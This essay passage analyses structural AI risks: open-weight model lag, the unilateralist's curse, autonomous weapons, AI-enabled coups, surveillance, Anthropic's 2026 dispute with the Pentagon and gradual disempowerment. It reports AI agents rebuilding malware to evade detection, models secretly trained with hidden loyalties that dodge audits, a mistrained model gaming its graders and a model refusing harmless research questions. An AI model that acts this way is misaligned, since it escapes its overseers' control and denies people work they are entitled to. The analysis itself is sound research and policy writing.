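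The trial doesn't refute the assumption either. It used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. An average over 153 volunteers is also weak evidence about the rare person who is talented, patient and determined. thezvi argues that a speed-up of 1.4 times is not very worrying, whereas enabling people to do something they could not do before would be.

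Anthropic now worries about misuse by experts as well as novices. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could not give "that same assurance" about today's models. Misuse by experts is harder to prevent because their questions look like ordinary science.

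### How far behind are open-weight models?

Even if Anthropic fixed every gap and its classifiers never failed, an attacker could still download an open-weight model. The developer of such a model cannot enforce safeguards on it because users can remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

Researchers measure the delay as the time since the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the delay in hacking ability had shortened. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a more recent estimate for hacking based on a newer Chinese model. It also estimates the delay in general ability.

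| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

The figures do not show a steady trend. The lag shrinks when someone publishes a strong open-weight model and grows when a closed developer releases a better one, so each estimate depends on when it was made. None of these estimates measures skill in biology. But if open-weight models trailed by even ten months there too, then since about March 2026 anyone could have downloaded the equivalent of Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic thought the stronger protections necessary.

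A careful developer of closed models therefore delays weaponisation, probably by several months for each new level of ability. Governments and companies can use those months to repair software or prepare vaccines. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that a smaller gap leaves people who defend computer systems less time to prepare.

### The unilateralist's curse

The least cautious developer can undo the caution of all the others. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If one developer becomes perfectly careful, the chance falls only to 37 per cent. Over three generations of models with the same odds, the chance of at least one such release rises to 79 per cent.

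Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this problem can arise even when everyone means well. Suppose ten developers honestly estimate whether publishing a model would do more good than harm. Their estimates differ because the evidence is uncertain. If each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic developer decides for all ten, and its estimate is more likely than the average estimate to be too optimistic.

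They propose that each member of a group give weight to the others' judgement. A developer that finds nine capable rivals holding back should treat this as evidence that it has overlooked something. A formal rule would be more effective. If each developer needed the agreement of one other to publish such a model, and each of the ten judged wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the chance of a release would fall from 40 to about 9 per cent.

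Real developers do not make mistakes independently, since they read the same research and sometimes hire the same people. Their shared opinions make it less likely that one developer will act against the others' judgement, but more likely that many will make the same mistake, so the rule would help less. It also wouldn't stop a developer that understood the danger and published anyway for profit or prestige.

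### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom extended the worry about a few dangerous actors in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they require rare materials and a large industry. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would never have tried it, but the few who did would have been enough to destroy civilisation.

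Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, states cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives are so varied that somebody would cause great destruction even if it harmed them too. Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

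Bostrom uses "black ball" to mean a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If he is right, careful engineers could not prevent the devastation, because the technology works as its inventors expect. He considers far more drastic remedies, including policing that could stop almost anyone in time. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials respond when software detects something suspicious. He admits that such a system could serve a tyrant. Critics regard this as a decisive objection, since a lasting tyranny is also a catastrophe, and people would be building it deliberately to avoid a danger that may not exist.

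Another objection is that the urn metaphor treats danger as a fixed property of each invention. An engineered virus is much less dangerous in a world with fast vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), the programmer Vitalik Buterin argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence. Bostrom also recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. They differ more over how much defences can protect people. A vaccine that takes months to produce may arrive too late for most people in a fast pandemic, while filters already installed in buildings would work from the first day.

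### Defences further downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers are in a poor position to prevent misuse, because a model lacks information about how its output will be used. The same persuasive email could go to customers or to victims of fraud. They would put most defences at the points an attack must pass through later. Email providers can filter fraudulent messages, software companies can find and repair flaws before criminals use them, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers request.

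Repairing software flaws has the great advantage of working whichever model the attacker uses. A repaired flaw stays repaired even if one developer publishes everything about its model. AI can also help by finding flaws to repair. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical software flaws in a month, though someone still has to fix each one and persuade users to install the update.

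AI also helps attackers get past some downstream defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that used Claude to check whether security products detected its malicious programs. When a product detected one, AI agents rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. In a separate criminal case, an attacker went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Defenders who rely on recognising known programs, or who take days to respond, will become less effective against such methods. Repairing the underlying flaws should be a more lasting defence.

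In biology, the checkpoint is the order for genetic material, when suppliers compare the requested sequences with lists of dangerous ones. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), researchers used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. Updated software caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work.

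DNA screening has a version of the unilateralist's curse, because an attacker can order from the least careful supplier. The physician Céline Gounder points to gaps in American screening and in federal rules for risky research (Gounder 2026, in *Anthropic report*). Still, a rule for suppliers is easier to enforce than a rule for everyone who owns a copy of a model, because a supplier ships a physical product to an address and can ask who the customer is. The main threat to this defence is machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, unless governments require the manufacturers to build in screening.

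### When the weapon is supposed to work

Commercial safeguards hinder some governments. The group that Anthropic links to Russia lost its access to Claude. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* also mentions six cases in which people used Claude to work on software for conventional weapons, including missiles and armed drones. But a government that loses access can switch to an open-weight model or build its own.

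When a state builds its own AI weapon, its engineers succeed if the weapon reliably hits what its commanders choose. Careful engineering makes the weapon less likely to mistake a bus for a tank and harder for an enemy to hijack. It does not protect the people the commanders intend to kill. If every weapons engineer in the world became fully careful, there would be fewer accidents, but deliberate mass killing could become easier. This part of weaponisation therefore fails the all-actors test.

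The pressure towards autonomy comes mainly from speed. Suppose 60 drones will reach a ship within two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. One officer can approve only 12 shots in that time. The navy can add officers, let each one approve a group of targets, or let the system fire without approval. This is why warships have for decades carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Radio jamming adds to the pressure, because a drone that needs a person's approval is useless once it loses its radio link, while an autonomous one can continue.

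Bob Work expected the United States to hold back from autonomous weapons unless they gave its adversaries an advantage in speed, but a rival may adopt the same condition. Neither side can see whether the other's software waits for human approval, so each has reason to prepare before it is sure. One side's mistaken belief could then lead both to adopt autonomous weapons, much as uncertainty about rivals can keep companies racing. American policy does not rule this out, since a 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot.

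### What arms control has achieved

States have sometimes agreed to give up whole classes of weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Even so, investigators found that Syria's government used chemical weapons after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme, partly inside an officially civilian agency.

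The Soviet programme is relevant to an estimate in Anthropic's Risk Report, which thezvi summarises. Anthropic estimated the risk that well-resourced groups would create and use a weapon much worse than COVID-19. It gave each group a 1 to 10 per cent chance of trying, each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and each finished weapon a 5 to 20 per cent chance of use in a decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.2 per cent per group (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2). Ten such groups would bring the risk to about 2 per cent a decade, which matches the upper estimate that thezvi reports. He thinks a 10 per cent chance of trying is too low for large states, given their record.

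Autonomous weapons are harder to control than chemical ones because inspectors can weigh a chemical but cannot tell whether a drone is autonomous by looking at it. A drone that requires human approval to attack when inspected may no longer require it after a software update. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the talks work by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three opposed.

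Agreements can also break down when members feel threatened. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided to leave. Their governments knew what landmines do to civilians, but argued that they could no longer do without a weapon that Russia was using.

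## Does better engineering prevent oppressive use or assist it?

A government that wants to watch and silence its citizens needs software that works. Grey and Segerie note that when people misuse an AI system, it "may function exactly as designed". In the earlier story of the president who cancels an election, careful engineering would have made every step easier for him. The program that looks for protest organisers would have picked out fewer of the wrong people, the censorship software would have missed fewer messages, and the automated police would never have misunderstood an order.

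Competence in the ordinary sense, building a system that reliably does what its operator asks, can therefore raise the risk of oppressive use. To lower that risk, engineers would have to limit what the operator can do, and the operator may be their customer, employer or government.

### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Anyone who tries needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the economy running. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament as planned, and the coup collapsed within three days.

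If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent. If an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, all 20 will obey only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If the officers were replaced by 20 copies of one AI model that also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the copies would tend to give the same answer, so the order would go through about 90 per cent of the time. Real officers watch each other and often obey together, so the true difference would be smaller. But a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would stop even those that human officers would obey.

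Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup. A head of state or a general could openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally rather than the law. The leader of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, so that military robots pass the army's tests and later turn against the government. If such a model helped build its successors, it might pass on the hidden loyalty. Finally, a few people in a company or government could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy until nobody could stop them.

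All three routes require AI that is far more capable than today's and that obeys the plotters. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because a plotter who has replaced people with AI can't easily use people to control the AI. A successful coup would therefore be a sign that alignment was working. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly worry that better methods of making models obey could increase catastrophic misuse.

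### Surveillance and censorship

Watching people requires much less capable AI, and governments have used it for years. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, compared almost 3 million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

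To find out whether these purchases worked, the economists used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a count of protests, because the weather doesn't depend on what the police buy. But places that bought a lot of software may also have hired more police or changed their tactics. The companies that won contracts produced about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, some of them for commercial customers, so spending on repression also helped to pay for innovation.

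The same economists found in a later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The imports from China coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions, but this may be because governments that are already becoming more autocratic buy more surveillance.

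Surveillance can also reduce a ruler's need for public goodwill, because a government that can identify its opponents has less reason to spend money on winning everyone's support. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that as digital surveillance spread in China, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

Propaganda used to take a great deal of labour. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that Chinese government workers fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. A language model could now write such posts for very little money, and the workers it replaced could no longer obstruct the work by leaking their instructions or refusing to write.

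### Limits on obedience

Developers could train models to refuse to take part. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave, tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's equivalent document lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models must never facilitate. But a model often can't tell whether an order is legitimate, because emergency powers may be lawful and the model has only the information its operator provides. A plotter could also split the work into harmless-looking tasks, as the president in the story did by claiming to look for terrorists.

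The developer has to want these refusals, and the developer or anyone else with a copy of the model's parameters can train them away. Refusals also conflict with preventing loss of control, because a model that disobeys on principle may disobey when its principles are wrong. Anthropic's answer is that Claude may openly decline an order but should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. This would preserve something like a soldier's right to refuse orders while ruling out mutiny. An operator could still shut the model down and use a more obedient one.

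AI models should be audited for hidden loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors who could only question a model detected nothing unless they already knew whom it served, while checks of the training data did better. Auditors therefore need access to the training data, which only the developer can give them. Honest executives and military customers have reason to want such an audit, since a hidden loyalty threatens them too. But an executive who had planted one would want to choose the auditor or withhold part of the data, so the auditor has to be someone no executive can dismiss.

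Usage logs could show who ordered a model to do what. They deter abuse only if someone outside the chain of command, such as a court or legislature, reads them, and the agency that runs the model would have to accept that oversight. The agency could also turn the logs off, as Anthropic did by accident for its contractors. A secret police force could use a complete record of what everyone asks an AI system, so it matters who holds the logs.

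Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing access to the strongest systems among several independent bodies, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. If a legislature and a court had systems as capable as the president's, they could check the president's plans. With several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's model would not affect the whole army. People outside the inner circle would want these measures, which would take an advantage away from those inside it. But whoever controls the computers could withdraw the shared access in a crisis, when the other bodies would need it most.

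### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government and Anthropic spent much of 2026 in dispute over limits of this kind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) had been using a special version of Claude called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

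In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements and have AI turn them into a file on every citizen, which no staff of human analysts could do. A promise to obey the law is also weak protection against a government that can change or reinterpret the law.

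On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Three days later, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate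 during a military operation, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. As of late November, the court had not decided whether to do so.

The appeals court's evidence included an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency. The district court considered what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Poorly designed refusals are therefore a political problem, because each harmless request a model rejects can be used to argue for a model that rejects nothing.

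Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute. He argued that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about vital operations. This is a good argument for battlefield systems, because a commander has to know in advance whether a system will work. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, where a delay seldom leads to deaths and officials' freedom to refuse is one of the public's protections.

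In a court filing quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials warned that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could bring such a designation. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic but argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that people's privacy should not depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and a company, and that Congress should pass laws to protect it.

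Congress has moved slowly. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the Senate's annual defence bill stalled that month. Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that incoming committee chairs had promised to investigate surveillance and AI companies.

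### One careful developer, or all of them

Anthropic's refusal is a real instance of the one-actor test, and it suggests that one developer can achieve little. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that, until shortly before the ban, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. By 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's report for the US Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. If the Pentagon had wanted to use AI for mass surveillance, Anthropic's limits would have delayed it by a few months at most.

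The lost contract cost Anthropic little. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, when the company's annualised revenue was $14 billion. The ban on dealing with contractors was a much greater threat. Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This competitive pressure came through a customer. The Pentagon could punish one supplier because others were willing to replace it.

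If everyone involved became more careful, the effect on oppressive use would depend on what developers built. If all developers became better at building what their customers order, the risk would not fall and might well rise. If they also trained their models to refuse illegitimate orders, oppression would become harder for governments that depend on commercial suppliers, but not for those with their own engineers or an open-weight model. More careful rulers would not reduce the risk, because it comes from their aims.

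Hidden loyalties are partly an exception, because competence can reduce some of the risk. A careful company can make it much harder for a spy or a single employee to tamper with a model by improving security, checking the training data and letting no one change a model alone. The company's own leaders are more difficult to guard against, because they can override its precautions.

### Ambition and the institutions that check it

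On one view, ambitious individuals cause oppression, and good institutions can contain them whatever technology they have. South Korea is an encouraging example. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside, some by climbing fences, and voted within three hours to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn, and the constitutional court removed him from office the following April.

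The vote succeeded partly because the soldiers held back. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Automated troops that obeyed the president might have cleared the building before anyone could vote. This supports the opposing view, that AI weakens the checks themselves. A constitution restrains a ruler only when people act on it, and much of that restraint has come from officials and soldiers who could refuse orders. If AI also replaced most workers, strikes would lose their force, and people could lose influence even if nobody set out to oppress them.

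The American dispute partly supports both views. A judge suspended part of the government's action within a month, and a federal agency then put Anthropic back on its list of approved suppliers. But War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's directions on defence. Congress can respond by withholding money, investigating or impeaching, but each works only if enough officials comply.

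Today, where a leader could seize power probably depends more on institutions than on AI. Beraja and colleagues' work on China suggests that AI can already weaken protest in an autocracy, but nobody has shown the same for an established democracy. AI would matter more as armies and police forces automate, unless legislatures first require the machines to refuse unlawful orders and give outsiders a way to check that they do. Comparing police forces that have automated with those that haven't, under the same constitution, would test this better than comparing countries, which differ in too many other ways.

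### Central control and concentrated power

Some measures against other catastrophes could make oppressive use more likely. A single national or international project would have no rivals to race against, and it could guard its models more closely than a dozen companies could. But its leaders would have exclusive access to the strongest systems, and no competitor could expose a hidden loyalty in them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), also from Forethought, concluded that centralising development would probably be a mistake, mainly for this reason.

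The trade-off depends on how dangerous it is to have many developers. If ten independent developers each have a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is about 40 per cent, as before. Merging them into one project with the same 5 per cent chance cuts that risk by about 35 percentage points, so the merger could be worthwhile even if it considerably increased the danger of dictatorship. If each developer's chance is only 1 per cent, the merger cuts the risk by less than 9 points, and a modest increase in the danger of dictatorship could cancel the benefit. Both the 5 and 1 per cent figures are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

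Safeguards against weaponisation raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A closed model denies help to terrorists, but it also makes everyone else depend on the company that runs it. To detect people working on pathogens, a developer has to scan its users' conversations, and a government could order it to scan them for dissent. The developer could limit its monitoring to specific dangers such as biological weapons, delete data it doesn't need and let outsiders inspect what it looks for. But a government that controlled both the developer and the inspectors could lift all these limits.

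## Could a catastrophe happen while every system works as intended?

Using AI to oppress people requires somebody who wants power. The strongest case for structural causes concerns catastrophes that nobody wants and that happen without careless engineers or broken machines. Some researchers think ordinary commerce and government could produce such a catastrophe, and others worry that wars could start the same way.

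### When the measure replaces the goal

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a slow catastrophe caused by AI that is very good at reaching measurable goals. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can send many messages and count which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure success. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score best, so Christiano expects it to improve work with easily measured results much faster than work like helping Bob decide.

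Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first it sends patrols to the right streets, and real crime falls too. Once the easy gains run out, the system finds that discouraging complaints also lowers reported crime. Officials notice and add a survey of how safe residents feel, so the system learns to make people feel safe. People keep correcting the measures until the corrections become too complicated for them to work out, and then they hand that job to AI systems that also pursue a score. Christiano thinks people would really be getting richer for some of this time, and that most of them might never agree at any one time that things had gone wrong.

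He presents this as a result of failing to make AI try to do what people want. The city did not intend its system to hide crime, so the system is misaligned by the definition used here, and part of the cause is technical difficulty. The argument also assumes that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine-learning models than for people and their institutions, a premise that *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies. Today's language models handle many vague requests well, which is some evidence against this premise. But developers still use scores to train them, and the model Anthropic deliberately mistrained learned to satisfy its graders instead of doing its tasks.

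### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a hypothetical future in which software helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities prefer to trade with each other because they close deals faster. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and they retire their remaining workers with generous packages.

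Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court that customers have suffered. Board members are no longer sure whether their companies serve people or only keep them quiet. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the web for their basic needs, and a government could shut it down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone they support. The web then gradually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

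Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate engineering before management, and in another, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. All the versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member.

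### Why institutions have served people

In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are opaque and end up at odds with people's survival, so a critic can still blame bad engineering. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if each AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions could not run without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies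 need their work. Governments have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, which limited the damage it could do before it died out with them.

If AI can do all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people, and people will lose the influence that came from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes and consumer choices would then have less influence too, since people would have less money to spend and could no longer threaten to strike. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

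### A treasury that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on people's work. If a tenth of workers go on strike for a year, the government loses about 8 per cent of its revenue. Twenty years later, AI does most jobs. The government now raises $200 billion, but only $10 billion comes from taxes on people's work, so the same strike would lose it 0.5 per cent. The finance minister would worry much more about a large AI company threatening to move abroad.

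The change also affects honest officials. Suppose an extra year of schooling costs the government $10,000 per student and used to bring in $15,000 in later taxes. If graduates can no longer find well-paid work, it may bring in only $2,000. A competent official asked how to use public money well will recommend fewer schools and more power stations. Ministers can still pay for the schools, but they would be doing so to benefit voters rather than to earn a return.

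Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income could prevent poverty, but they argue that this remedy would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, instead of the government depending on them.

Their closest real examples are "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and have less need to consult their people. The evidence from these states is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals do not generally lead to dictatorship, though other scholars disagree. AI could also reduce a state's need for its people more than oil does, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and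 army.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

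Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers attack power grids through household devices. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The story includes hackers and bioterrorists, so it is not a pure case of systems working as intended, but it shows how the final event could mislead investigators. If a cyberattack brought down a society this fragile, they would probably blame the attackers, even though a healthier society would have survived the same attack.

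Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does not require a final event, but a slow decline may not stay slow. In the discussion of Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), a reader, Donald Hobson, argued that a system pursuing a simple measure hard enough would not stop at ordinary policies. Software that reduces crime through education might eventually rewire people's brains, and the catastrophe would then be a decisive event.

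### Railway timetables and nuclear forces

War can lead to catastrophe faster. In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor made famous the argument that railway timetables helped cause the First World War. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

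Many historians give the timetables a smaller role. Germany's general staff had maintained a plan for an eastern deployment until 1913, so its lack of an alternative was a recent choice. Russia's army could have waited at the border after mobilising, whereas Germany's plan required an attack on Belgium within days. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the leaders understood what mobilisation would probably lead to and went ahead anyway. Others, following Fritz Fischer, think Germany's leaders wanted a war or willingly risked one. On these accounts, the timetables left less time for diplomacy, but leaders still decided whether to go to war. A more careful German staff might have given the Kaiser another option, which makes 1914 a weaker example of a purely structural cause than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's use of it suggests.

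Their example of AI that finds hidden missile submarines, which gives both sides reason to strike early, may be better. Suppose a country keeps four submarines at sea and a rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each. The rival's chance of finding all four is 0.01 per cent (0.1⁴). If AI that analyses sonar and satellite data raises the chance for each submarine to 80 per cent, the chance of finding all four rises to 41 per cent. A government that feared losing its whole force might even let software retaliate at the first warning. No country is publicly known to be able to track submarines this well, and AI might also help to hide them, but if a war did start this way, the cause would be sensors working as intended.

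Critch's "flash war" does involve a fault. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system wrongly reports an attack, and everyone dies. Better software would make this less likely, but Critch points out that the false alarm is deadly only because of the countries' threats. In his second version, people check the alarm, but they have public instructions to retaliate, so the result is the same. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, but a person in his position can prevent a war only if the rules allow them to act on their doubts.

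### Would AI advisers warn people?

Christiano objected to the production web story that AI systems that do what their owners want should also warn them of a disaster. He asked why an automated chief executive that served its board would not explain to the board what was happening. An executive that kept the board satisfied while letting its members starve would be plainly misaligned, so in his view the story is dangerous only to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

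Critch replied that the board itself would have cut back the meetings. The board knows that frequent consultation keeps the company closer to its wishes, but consultation is slow and rivals have stopped doing it. Every board would like the others to slow down, but they fail to agree. The software may even warn that it will serve the board less well with fewer meetings, and the board tells it to carry on.

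Other critics think governments would step in. A few states control most of the world's economy and have avoided nuclear war for decades. If trustworthy AI told their leaders that they and everyone they knew would die, the leaders would have strong reasons to make a deal. This argument is persuasive when the danger is clear and imminent, but less so in the treasury example, where an honest adviser could report only that citizens' influence had fallen a little again this year while incomes had risen. Even with good advice, leaders may fail to agree because they doubt that their rivals will keep a promise.

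### Would voters and owners act in time?

People might keep their influence by owning all the AI systems, since the profits would then go to them. The podcaster Rob Wiblin raised this possibility with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, who thinks competition would still create a race to the bottom, even if everyone's own AI were perfectly aligned with them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That example supports only part of their claim, because it shows one group of people replacing another. Relying on ownership would also leave out the many people who own almost nothing that would pay them an income.

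Voters have a stronger position than the treasury example implies. Retired people pay little tax on work and rarely strike, yet politicians in many democracies carefully protect their pensions because pensioners vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose work is no longer needed. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to retire and often have parents to support. If nobody worked, people would have to rely on their votes without such allies, and on officials and police to respect the result.

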